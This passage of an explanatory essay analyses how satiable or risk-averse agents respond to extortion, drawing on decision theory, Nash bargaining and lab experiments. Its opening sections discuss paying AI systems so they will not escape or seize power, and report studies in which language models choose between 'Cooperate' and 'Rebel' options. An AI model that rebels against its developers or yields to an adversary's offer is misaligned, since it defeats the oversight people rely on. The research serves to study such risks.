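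The relevant period depends on whether a later disaster can undo the AI's gains. If the AI has turned its pay into paperclips and cares only that they were made, no disaster can undo that gain, and Thornley's reply works. If it has $800 in an account that the developers can empty, it has 0.9997 units of utility to lose and at most 0.0003 to gain, so it should care about the risk over the whole century, as Wei Dai said.

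In his discussion of safety research, Thornley calls it "banking" when an AI uses its pay in a way that a later catastrophe can't undo. He thinks an AI with almost any goal could do this. Even one that wanted paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space. Developers who let an AI spend its pay promptly would give it less reason to escape and leave an adversary less to destroy. They could also still motivate the AI with further pay, because banking $400 doesn't change how much a CARA agent values the next $400 relative to any other gain.

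On the captured object, he answered that the developers would be giving the AI something it values, not holding something they had taken from it. He suggested comparing the AI to a person whose salary, perhaps more than a billion dollars a year, satisfies nearly every want, and who will lose the job if caught undermining the employer.

### What experiments have tested

The proposal depends on whether developers can make AIs risk-averse. They can train an AI on small gambles, but its choice between cooperating and seizing power would involve far larger stakes than any it had seen in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion carries over to larger stakes. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with prizes up to 98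 orders of magnitude larger. Each choice was between a "Cooperate" option with a better chance of a moderate payoff and a "Rebel" option with a worse chance of a huge one.

Before training, the model chose Cooperate about 2% of the time. The table shows what happened after each kind of training.

| Method | What it involves | Rate of choosing Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on 1,000 worked answers | About 70% |
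| Tie training | The same, with 300 questions replaced by ones that have tied best options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Training on 600 pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger versions of the model and in models from two other families. They concluded that the risk aversion wasn't yet consistent enough to rely on. A model that still takes the long shot about 30% of the time might accept an adversary's enormous but doubtful offer, which is what the proposal is supposed to prevent.

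In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models using a description of the kind of agent they wanted instead of sample gambles. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of statements such as "I am content with enough", which also specified CARA with α at 0.01. They put the constitution in the instructions of one copy of each model and trained a second copy, without those instructions, to respond as the first would to 960 open-ended situations involving uncertainty. They did this with two Qwen models and two Gemma models.

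The Gemma models ended up nearly as risk-averse as the copies that could read the constitution, while the Qwen models changed much less on the standard questions. Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a longer piece of work or replacing numbers with words like "likely". In these formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the earlier methods. On Gemma, the earlier methods did as well or better.

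The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. This could matter for threats, because a higher α sharply lowers the concession threshold.

Dhoot and colleagues also report that, as a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This shift might make an AI less worried about what its employer could do decades later, as Thornley's argument requires. It might also weaken promises of deferred pay and threats that an adversary could carry out only after winning.

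Neither project tested how its models respond to threats. All the questions Zhang and colleagues released are choices between gambles, and none of the further evaluations Dhoot and colleagues list involves a threat. The 2026 work on surrogate goals mentioned earlier deals with language models under threat, but its purpose is to redirect threats, not to measure the effect of risk aversion.

But some of the gambles come close. In one, the model has $70,000 in the bank. The first option gives it an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second gives it a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second is worth far more on average, but the training is meant to make the model choose the first because it carries a lower risk of losing everything.

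Wei Dai's adversary relies on the same preference. If obeying carried a 14% risk of ruin and refusing a 22% risk, a model that had learned this preference would obey. These gambles leave out the developers' side, since the model is told the odds and doesn't have to judge who is watching it or whose word to trust. A direct test would give the model a threat, a record of how its developers had treated it, and a way to report the threat, then vary how reliable the developers and the threatener were to see when the model's answer changed.

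## Whether paying brings more threats, and whether the agent minds

An agent that gives in may show others that threats against it work. It then loses more than was demanded, perhaps much more, and Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that this is one reason so many people feel one should never give in. In ordinary bargaining, by contrast, being known to agree to reasonable trades helps, because it attracts people who want to trade.

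To allow for this, the agent has to compare policies instead of single answers. Suppose threateners approach a target that always pays at a rate a, and one that always refuses at a rate b. Let c be the utility the target loses by paying once, and H the utility it loses if the threatener carries out the threat, which happens after a refusal with probability p. Over time the payer loses a × c and the refuser loses b × p × H, so refusing is better when

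b/a < c/(pH).

The left side is the share of threats that would remain if the target switched from paying to refusing. The c/H on the right is the concession threshold, p*. If p is below the threshold, the right side is above 1, and the target should refuse even if refusing deters nobody. If p is above the threshold, only deterrence can justify refusing.

In the usual example, a threatener demands 10 units and threatens to destroy 100, with an even chance that it would carry out the threat. An agent that values every unit equally should refuse if refusing cuts the number of threats to less than a fifth of what it would face by paying. The quadratic agent at its satiation point should refuse only if refusing cuts them to less than a fiftieth. Its utility is nearly flat around that point, so it loses little by giving up 10 units and has less reason to deter future threats.

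Suppose refusing would prevent 90% of threats. The quadratic agent then faces ten threats as a payer for every one it would face as a refuser. Paying ten times reduces its utility by 1,000 if its resources recover between payments. Refusing once carries an even chance of losing 100 units of resources, which reduces its utility by 5,000 on average. It should therefore pay, even though it knows that paying attracts threats. An agent that values every unit equally would lose 100 by paying and an average of 50 by refusing, so it should refuse.

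The ratio b/a varies with the kind of threat, and records of ransom payments give some idea of it. Baumann says that a policy of never giving in becomes more attractive when there are many potential threateners. In the inequality, having more threateners doesn't have this effect by itself, since doubling their number doubles both a and b. Their number does matter if one refusal can deter all of them, or if each payment hurts more than the last.

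### When small payments add up

Each payment lowers the quadratic agent's utility by more than the last, unless something replaces what the agent has lost. The first payment of 10 lowers its utility by 100, the second by 300 and the tenth by 1,900. All ten together lower it by 10,000, the same amount as if the threatener destroyed 100 units at once.

An agent that considers only the demand in front of it will notice this too late. Suppose each threat has a 4% chance of being real, and one refusal settles the matter because the threatener then either carries out the threat or gives up. The agent's threshold is 1% for the first demand, 2.5% for the second, 3.6% for the third and 4.4% for the fourth, so it pays three times and then refuses. By then it has lost 900 in utility. It loses another 640 on average by refusing, because losing 100 units is worse when the agent is already 30 short. If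 it had refused the first demand, its average loss would have been 400.

An agent that foresees the whole series does better. It either refuses at once or pays every time, because if it were going to refuse later, it could refuse at the start and keep what it would have paid. The table shows how likely the threat must be before the agent prefers to pay every time.

| Demands for 10 units | Every unit valued equally | Quadratic, losses not replaced | Quadratic, losses replaced each time |
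|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

If the quadratic agent looks ahead, it becomes more stubborn the more demands it expects, and when it expects ten it is as stubborn as the agent that values every unit equally. This is the best reply to the claim that a satiable agent will hand over its wealth a little at a time.

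The reply fails if the agent's resources recover between demands, as they would with a salary or a steady return on investments. A quadratic agent that earns back 10 units each time is as willing to meet ten demands as the other agent is to meet one. A threatener who understood this would ask for little and give the target time to recover.

If a CARA agent considers one demand at a time, its threshold stays the same however many demands it has already met, because the threshold doesn't depend on its wealth. With α at 0.01 the threshold is 0.061, so at a 7% risk the agent will keep paying until it has nothing left. If it foresaw ten demands, it would see that together they cost as much as the threatened harm, and would refuse the first.

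A satiable agent can give in to threats without losing utility only until its surplus runs out. If it needs 100 units, holds 150 and gets nothing from the rest, it can meet five demands for 10, but a sixth will reduce its utility. Giving up resources also makes it more vulnerable to later threats. With 150 units it can ignore a threat to destroy 40, but after giving up 30, the same threat would leave it 20 units short if carried out. So an agent that expects more threats has a reason to keep resources it has no other use for.

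### A reputation for refusing

Even when deterrence would be worthwhile, the target has to make threateners expect a refusal. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) is the classic demonstration of why this is hard. A chain store faces possible competitors in one market after another. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both.

In the last market, the chain has no later competitors to frighten off, so it will share that market whatever has happened before. Fighting in the next-to-last market therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so the chain will share that market too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a competitor who reasons like this will expect the chain to share the market even if it has fought everyone so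 far. Yet it seems obvious that the chain should fight the early competitors to frighten off the later ones, and Selten called this conflict between the logic and plausible behavior a paradox.

The same logic applies to a target that would rather pay than risk punishment. It will pay the last threatener, so it gains nothing by refusing the one before, and so on back to the first.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) avoids the paradox by assuming that competitors see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Sharing a market would prove that it doesn't, so an ordinary chain also fights, to keep competitors unsure. If a competitor would gain as much from a peaceful welcome as it would lose in a price war, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough to keep competitors out as long as more than ten markets remain, and the chain starts to give way only towards the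 end.

Milgrom and Roberts get the same pattern when competitors suspect instead that the chain may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. They also find that a reputation is worth more when its owner will have more chances to use it.

The effect requires very little doubt. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that it can survive even if every competitor knows the chain dislikes price wars, as long as they aren't sure the others know. A satiable target might therefore deter threats even if each threatener privately knew how little the target would lose by paying.

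Building a reputation for refusing is worthwhile for the target only if it deters enough later threats. By refusing, the target takes an average loss of pH instead of the smaller loss c from giving in, so it loses an extra pH − c. It then avoids losing c for each later threat it deters. At an even chance of punishment, the agent that values every unit equally loses an extra 40 and avoids losing 10 per deterred threat, so it has to deter more than four threats to come out ahead. The quadratic agent at its satiation point loses an extra 4,900 and avoids losing 100 per deterred threat, so it has to deter more than 49.

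The target may also care less about later threats than about the present one, because they are far off or may never come. Call the weight it puts on the next threat, relative to this one, its discount factor. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain gives in to the first challenge if its discount factor is too low. With the target's gains and losses put in place of the chain's, this happens when

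discount factor < 1 − c/(pH).

This is the same ratio as in the policy inequality. Above that level, deterrence can work if enough threats remain. The table gives both requirements for p = 0.5, assuming the agent's resources recover between threats.

| Agent | p* | Later threats a refusal must deter | Lowest discount factor at which reputation can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit valued equally | 0.10 | More than 4 | 0.80 |
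| Quadratic, gap of 100 | 0.07 | More than 6 | 0.86 |
| Quadratic, gap of 10 | 0.025 | More than 19 | 0.95 |
| Quadratic, at satiation point | 0.01 | More than 49 | 0.98 |
| Surplus covers the demand but not the harm | 0 | No number is enough | None |

If each threat counts for 10% less than the one before, the first two agents may find it worthwhile to build a reputation for refusing, but the others will pay. Threateners who know this risk little by threatening the others.

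These models also assume that later challengers can see what happened to earlier ones. A target that refuses in private still risks having the threat carried out, but it doesn't build a reputation for refusing. A target that already has that reputation may keep it after giving in, if later challengers don't find out.

The threatener may also have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson study a case in which one competitor keeps returning and neither side is sure how tough the other is. Both may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first. Baumann expects that carrying out threats usually damages a threatener's standing, but it can also make later threats more believable, as it might for the mafia. Against such a threatener p is higher, so refusing brings a larger expected loss. If p rose from one half to nearly 1, the quadratic agent would need refusal to cut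 threats to about a hundredth instead of a fiftieth.

### When the threatener can predict the answer

If nobody else will hear about a threat and the threatener will never return, refusing won't help the target's reputation. Some decision theorists think the target may still have a reason to refuse if the threatener chose whom to threaten by predicting how they would respond.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her target $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once the program is running she can't stop it. She runs it only if she predicts the target will pay.

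Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses between acts by comparing what each would cause. By the time the target reads the demand, the program is running, and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1 million, so the theory recommends paying. Under functional decision theory, the target considers what would follow if its way of making decisions led it to pay or to refuse. The blackmailer based her prediction on that way of making decisions, so if it led to refusal, she would have foreseen this and probably wouldn't have run the program. The theory therefore recommends refusing, even after the demand has arrived.

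Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same answer through what they call policy selection. The agent works out the best rule for responding to anything it might observe, then follows it. Such an agent is "updateless" because it chooses the rule before taking account of what it has seen. Their example is an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code can demand $100 million from the AI by threatening to release a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each.

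They also show why the AI can't always solve the problem by reprogramming itself to refuse. Suppose the researcher predicts the AI's behavior from its original code, and the AI then gets a chance to change itself. An AI that follows causal decision theory will think that changing itself can't affect a prediction based on the old code, so it sees no point in becoming an agent that refuses. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus.

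The shape of utility still matters for agents that reason in these ways. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. A target that would refuse has a 0.09% chance of losing $1 million, so it loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 it would pay. At an error rate of 0.11%, the average loss would be $1,100 and functional decision theory would recommend paying. (The paper prints this error rate as 0.011%, apparently by mistake.) Paying and refusing are equally good at 0.1%, which is the demand divided by the harm. This is the policy inequality again, with a equal to 1, b equal to the error rate, and p equal to 1 because nobody can stop the program.

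That calculation values every dollar equally. A quadratic agent at its satiation point should refuse only if the error rate is below one in a million. If the blackmailer made one mistake in 10,000, then under functional decision theory an agent that values every dollar equally should refuse and the satiated one should pay. An agent whose surplus covered the $1,000 should pay if the blackmailer ever made mistakes, and would be indifferent if she never did. Satiation makes much less difference in the stock-market case, because the demand is two thirds of the harm. The AI should refuse if the error rate is below 67% when it values every dollar equally, and below 44% when it is quadratic and at its satiation point.

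The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the case for functional decision theory for a journal, thinks the advice to refuse is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't send a useful signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Someone who refuses might have been less likely to face blackmail, but you already face it and can no longer choose to avoid it.

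In the comments, a reader quotes the reply that you may be only the version of yourself in the blackmailer's prediction. If so, refusing would stop the blackmailer from making the real threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory might do better over their lifetimes. He also points out that, among agents facing blackmail, those who pay do much better. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. The disagreement is partly about what a decision theory is for. Schwarz is advising someone who has received the threat. An engineer who wants to build an agent that attracts few threats has to consider how it would respond to threats that never arrive, and Schwarz agrees that engineers can reasonably consider this.

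The two theories rarely disagree in his example. If ruin would cost $1 million and every dollar counts equally, an agent following functional decision theory should refuse to pay $1 only when the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a million. For a quadratic agent at its satiation point, the rate must be below one in a trillion. A real blackmailer is unlikely to be that accurate, so this agent should pay under both theories.

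Prediction doesn't always favor the target, either. Baumann considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might make no threat because the target is certain to refuse, but the target might equally well give in because the threatener is certain to carry out its threats. He sees no obvious solution. If threateners make threats regardless of what they predict, refusing doesn't deter them, and b equals a.

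A target facing a good predictor can also pay some of the time without becoming worth threatening. Alice's demand for $1,000, for example, is profitable on average only if Bob gives in more than a third of the time. If he gives in to 30% of threats at random, she has no reason to threaten him, and if she does so by mistake, he still has some chance of escaping the button. If she demands only $10, he can give in 97% of the time and still not be worth threatening. An agent that minds only large payments could therefore give in to small demands very often without attracting this threat. It would lose that protection against someone who could threaten it more cheaply.

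### A penalty for giving in

Schwarz prefers to make an agent refuse threats by changing what it cares about. A proud person who would rather be ruined than submit has an ordinary reason to refuse, and blackmailers who know this will usually leave that person alone.

Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, describes an agent that can lower the utility it assigns to any outcome whenever it likes, but can never raise it again. It might do this by making a promise, or by building a robot that will zap it if it does a certain thing. Pruss suggests that such an agent should attach a penalty to giving in to blackmailers who are good at predicting it and who wouldn't have tried if they had expected a refusal.

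A simple resolution to refuse would be weaker than the penalty, because the agent would do better to drop the resolution once the threat arrived. It can't drop the penalty, because it can't raise its utility for giving in. It could still make itself give in by lowering its utility for refusing, but that wouldn't benefit it.

One of Pruss's readers traces the basic logic to Schelling's work in the 1960s and notes that guilt and other people's disapproval already punish us for breaking commitments. Governments can create a similar penalty for themselves by making a commitment public. Baumann mentions the American policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists, which the government would lose credibility by breaking.

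A penalty for giving in restores the loss of utility that satiation removed. A penalty of k units raises the threshold from c/H to (c + k)/H. To be able to refuse when the chance of punishment is one half, an agent that values every unit equally needs a penalty of 40, which is 40% of the threatened harm. The quadratic agent at its satiation point needs 4,900, which is 49% of the harm it faces and so only a slightly larger share.

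The kind of penalty matters more. A fine of 40 units of resources is enough for the agent that values every unit equally, but the quadratic agent would need a fine of about 61, because losing the first units hurts it so little. If an agent has a surplus, a fine won't hurt it until the surplus is gone. But a zap from a robot or a feeling of shame can hurt it just as much however rich it is.

But the agent also has to want the penalty. A penalty that works makes the agent refuse, so adopting it is worthwhile only when refusing is the better policy. In that comparison, c is what the agent loses by paying when there is no penalty. At an even chance of punishment, the quadratic agent at its satiation point should build the robot only if doing so will cut threats to less than a fiftieth of their number, the same threshold as before. An agent whose surplus covers every demand, and refills each time,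 has no reason to build it. Pruss's argument works because he imagines a blackmailer who predicts very well and won't take the risk, so b is close to zero.

Other people may have more reason than the agent to want the penalty, because each payment rewards the threatener and may encourage threats against someone who would miss the money. Baumann compares measures against extortion to a public good. Most agents would gain if threats became harder to make, but each is tempted to leave the work to others, and those with the most to lose from extortion will tend to do more of the work. A satiable agent that hardly minds paying will do little, so its employer or neighbors might have to impose the penalty themselves. For example, an AI's developers could stop its pay whenever it gave in to an adversary.

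## What bargaining theory says when the demand is negotiable

In the cases so far, the threatener names a demand and the target either meets it or refuses. If the two can haggle, the target can also offer less, and how much it ends up conceding measures how readily it gives in.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

The standard theory comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It concerns two people who would both gain from an agreement but must agree on how to share the gain. Nash assumes that they are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences.

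Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two people's gains in utility, each measured against what that person would get if talks failed. If two people can split $100, get nothing if talks fail, and value every dollar equally, the solution is an even split. Its product is 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 70–30 split gives only 2,100.

Nash showed that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions. No other agreement would be better for both people than the one chosen. Two people in identical positions gain equally. Removing agreements they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose, and neither does rescaling either person's utility.

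The last condition avoids the problem with Baumann's ratio t, which compares Bob's loss with Alice's. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by five multiplies every product by five, so the same agreement still has the largest product.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Nash's 1950 paper leaves out threats because it assumes that neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover them. Each side first chooses a threat, which is what it will do if talks fail. The two threats set the outcome from which both sides measure their gains, and the product rule then determines the agreement.

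At a Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi explained that the players in such games can make irrevocable threats. Alice must press her button if talks fail, even though she would then prefer not to. The theory therefore assumes the commitment that Ellsberg considered so difficult to achieve.

Suppose Alice can commit herself in this way. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. If Bob pays x dollars, Alice is better off by x + 500 than if talks fail, and Bob is better off by 10,000 − x. The product of these two gains is largest when x is $4,750, half the difference between the two losses and well above the $1,000 Alice originally demanded.

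Bob now has the button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If both threaten to press their buttons, failing to agree costs Bob $11,000 and Alice $2,500, so he pays her $4,250. His button saves him $500, although it slightly lowered his concession threshold when her demand was fixed.

The same rule helps answer Baumann's question of how big a threat to make. If both sides value every dollar equally, Alice gains from a bigger threat as long as each extra dollar of damage to Bob costs her less than a dollar. If damage always costs her five cents per dollar, she should threaten as much damage as she can. But suppose that destroying $10,000 costs her $500 and each doubling of the damage quadruples the cost. She should threaten $100,000 of damage and no more, even if Bob has far more to lose. Carrying out that threat would cost her $50,000, and Bob would pay her $25,000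 to avoid it.

### Which side gives way next

Nash's rule gives the final agreement but doesn't describe the haggling. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had a theory of who makes the next concession. *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (Bishop, 1964) reports that Harsanyi restated that theory in terms of utility and showed that it leads to the same agreement as Nash's rule.

At any point in the talks, each side can accept the other's latest offer or hold out for its own. Holding out risks a breakdown. The greatest risk of breakdown that a side would accept is

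(utility of its own offer − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of its own offer − utility if talks fail).

The side with the lower limit makes the next concession.

If the target offers to pay nothing, its limit is the concession threshold, p*. Zeuthen's rule also gives the threatener a limit. In the original example, Alice would accept up to a two-in-three risk of breakdown to get $1,000 instead of nothing, while Bob would accept only a one-in-ten risk to avoid paying it. Bob's limit is lower, so he concedes. If Alice lost nothing by carrying out the threat, she would be no worse off holding out against an offer of nothing, so her limit would be 1.

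Satiation can change which side concedes next. Suppose a threatener would lose nothing by carrying out its threat to destroy 100 of the target's units. It demands 70 units, and the target offers 40. The threatener's limit is 30/70, or 0.43. A target that values every unit equally would keep 60 units under its own offer and 30 under the threatener's demand, so its limit is 0.50 and the threatener concedes. Compared with being punished, the quadratic target at its satiation point gains 8,400 in utility under its own offer and 5,100 under the threatener's demand. Its limit is 0.39, which is lower than the threatener's, so the target concedes instead.

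The rule leads to Nash's solution because the side with the lower limit always makes the offer with the smaller product of gains. When the target values every unit equally, the product is 2,100 for the threatener's offer and 2,400 for the target's. With the quadratic target, the products are 357,000 and 336,000, respectively.

### What a satiable target pays

Suppose again that the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat and is certain to do so if talks fail. The threatener values every unit equally, so the solution is the payment x that maximizes

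x × [u(w − x) − u(w − h)].

If the target also values every unit equally, it pays h/2. For the quadratic target at its satiation point, the second factor is h² − x², and the best x is h/√3, or about 0.58h. When the threat is to destroy 100 units, satiation raises the payment only from 50 to about 58. In contrast, when the demand was fixed at 10, the satiated target's threshold for paying was a tenth of the other target's.

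The effect is small because the target's position strengthens as the payment rises. The product stops growing when adding 1% to the payment reduces the target's gain from settling by 1%. At a payment of 50, adding 1% reduces the quadratic target's gain by only about two thirds of a percent, so the threatener can still push for more. At 58, the two percentages are equal. Rasmusen builds a bargaining model on the similar intuition that toughness risks a breakdown, so whoever is getting the bigger share has less reason to be tough.

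A surplus can matter more. If the target values every unit equally up to its satiation point and its surplus m is smaller than the threatened loss h, it pays the larger of h/2 and m. An agent that needs 100 units and holds 150 pays 50 to avoid losing 60, whereas one that valued every unit equally would pay 30. If the threat is to destroy 120, both pay 60, because the surplus makes a difference only when it is more than half the threatened loss. If the surplus covers the whole loss, the target gains nothing by settling.

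Utility that levels off faster than quadratic utility also raises the payment. A target with CARA utility and α = 0.01 pays about 56 units to avoid losing 100, but 782 to avoid losing 1,000. It pays a larger share of the bigger loss because keeping its last few units is worth much more to it than keeping the rest.

### If the threatener might be bluffing

In these examples, the threatener always carries out the threat if talks fail. Satiation has a much larger effect when the target has doubts.

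Suppose both sides believe that the target will be punished with probability p if bargaining breaks down. A target that values every unit equally then hands over ph/2, while the quadratic target at its satiation point hands over h√(p/3). The table compares a threat to destroy 100 units that is certain to be carried out with one that has a 1% chance of being carried out.

| Target | Pays if punishment is certain | Pays at a 1% risk |
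|---|---|---|
| Every unit valued equally | 50 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic, gap of 100 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic, gap of 10 | 57 | 2.5 |
| Quadratic, at satiation point | 58 | 5.8 |
| Surplus of 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Surplus of 80 | 80 | 80 |

At a 1% risk, the satiated target with quadratic utility gives up more than 11 times as much as a target that values every unit equally. Bargaining roughly halves what each would have given up to meet a fixed demand, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The targets with a surplus still give up all of it.

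Bargaining power has a similar effect. Kıbrıs (2008) describes a version of Nash's rule that weights the two sides unequally in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. If a threatener who is sure to carry out the threat has only a tenth of the weight, a target that values every unit equally gives up 10 of the 100 units, and the quadratic target gives up 23. If the threatener has nine tenths, both give up about 90. So satiation matters most against threateners who are weak or hard to believe, as it did with a fixed demand.

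### Risk aversion as a handicap

The quadratic target's worse deal is an example of a general result that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. If two people bargain over riskless outcomes and one becomes more risk-averse, Nash's solution gives that person less and the other more.

Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If neither side is risk-averse, they settle on one half. If the country becomes risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, they settle on one third. The country is then keener to avoid a breakdown, because even a small tariff gives it much of the utility it could hope for.

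The result holds under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as well as Nash's. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal, and satiable agents give up more than under Nash's rule. The agent with a quadratic target gives up 62 of the 100 units, and the agent with a surplus of 50 gives up about 76, rather than 60 under Nash's rule, to avoid losing 120.

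But risk aversion doesn't always weaken a bargainer. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that under Nash's rule, aversion to gambles that include a breakdown or a very bad deal weakens a bargainer, while its attitude to gambles between good deals doesn't matter. They describe a bargainer who desperately wants a deal but hardly cares which one. It is indifferent to nearly all risks but gets a tiny share, while an opponent who is more averse to almost every gamble does much better.

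A target with a surplus of 95 units that faces a loss of 100 is in much the same position. The loss would take five units it needs, and it has no use for the surplus, so it gives up all 95 to prevent the loss. An observer could watch it make many gambles with its surplus and never see a sign of risk aversion.

The 1981 result can also fail when the two sides don't know each other's preferences. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. He finds that a change in one person's risk aversion can leave the opponent worse off, and that someone may want to appear more risk-averse than they are. A target that doesn't much mind paying, but can't prove it, may therefore avoid the worse deal that Nash's solution predicts.

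### When paying is the gamble

Risk aversion can change from a handicap into an advantage if the agreement itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a player worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse player needs better terms to accept such a risk, and so may end up with a better deal.

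Extortion doesn't normally meet this condition. If payment ends the matter, paying is the safe choice and the threatened harm is the worst outcome. Extortion does meet the condition if the threatener might take the money and do the harm anyway. The target could then lose both the payment and the h units, which is worse than if it had refused.

Suppose the threatener will certainly punish a target that refuses, but may also punish one that has paid. The table shows how much each kind of target pays when the threatened loss is 100.

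| Chance of punishment after paying | Every unit valued equally | Quadratic, at satiation point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 58 |
| 10% | 45 | 49 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 25 | 19 |

The satiated target is the tougher bargainer when the chance of betrayal is above 20%, because its last units are nearly worthless only while it keeps the rest. If it gives up 40 units and is then betrayed, losing another 100, those 40 would have been worth a great deal to it.

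A satiable target can pay less than an agent that values every unit equally when both are unsure whether paying will prevent punishment, but it pays more when they are unsure whether refusing will bring punishment.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

In *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, Roth (1986) describes three studies he ran with Murnighan and Schoumaker to test both predictions. They first measured how risk-averse each participant was by offering choices such as $5 for certain or a gamble between $16 and $4. They then paired more risk-averse participants with less risk-averse ones.

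Each pair of players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. A player's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a large prize instead of a small one. If the pair failed to agree in time, each player received a fixed disagreement prize. In one game, the disagreement prize was bigger than the small prize, so a player who made a deal and lost the lottery ended up worse off than with no deal. In the other game, it was smaller than the small prize, so any deal was better than none.

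The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will do better in the game where a deal could turn out worse than no deal. The results supported this, but Roth reports that the effect of risk aversion was smaller than some effects the theory doesn't predict.

In one of his earlier experiments, two players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets, which set each player's chance of winning a prize. One could win $20 and the other $5, and the loser got nothing. Because each player had only two possible outcomes, risk aversion has no effect, and Nash's theory predicts an equal split. Many pairs did split the tickets equally. But when the $5 player knew both prizes, many pairs gave the $20 player only about 20% of the tickets, so that both would win $4 on average. Fairness moved some agreements by about 30 percentage points, while satiation moved the payment in the quadratic example by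 only eight units in 100. In a real negotiation over a believable threat, fairness or a convenient round number could easily matter more than satiation.

People bargaining over $16 are also far from having all the money they could use, so the studies test risk aversion but not satiation. An experimenter could come closer to testing satiation by paying participants for tokens only up to a limit, which would give them an artificial satiation point and surplus tokens.

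Later work separated risk aversion from beliefs about what happens if talks fail. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out that the two are easy to confuse. Suppose failure means an even chance of $100 or $200. Someone whose utility is the square root of money would settle for about $146. But if that person thought the chance of $200 was 54%, they would hold out for about $150, the same as a risk-neutral person with accurate beliefs.

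Dickinson had 63 pairs bargain over $2 in each of 15 rounds. He measured their risk aversion beforehand with ten choices between safer and riskier gambles. In five rounds, both players got nothing without an agreement. In the other ten, a random draw divided the money if they failed to agree, and the players first said what they expected the draw to give on average.

The average participant was slightly risk-averse but optimistic about the draw. Pairs failed to agree in 18% of rounds when failure destroyed the money, and in about 60% when it led to a draw. More optimistic pairs were significantly more likely to fail, but risk aversion had no clear effect on the failure rate. More risk-averse sellers (the players who wanted a higher number) took final positions that were worse for them by about 10 cents of the $2, and settled for less. Dickinson found no such effect on buyers' final positions.

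How much a threat frightens a satiable target may therefore depend on the target's optimism as well as its utility. Dickinson's participants were more optimistic when the draw was more uncertain. Ellsberg suggested leaving the target unsure what the threatener would do, but an unsure target can more easily persuade itself that nothing will happen. Similarly, Dickinson expects that reducing uncertainty about what happens if the parties fail to agree would settle more disputes than increasing it.

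*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports an experiment in which pairs negotiated a fixed payment to one player, while the other kept whatever was left of a random amount. The players who bore the risk got extra money for doing so, in line with Roth and Rothblum's reasoning. Contrary to the theory, the less risk-averse of these players gained the most. A risk-averse target that fears betrayal therefore has good reason to demand better terms, but may not be good at getting them.

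## Evidence from ransoms, insurance and lawsuits

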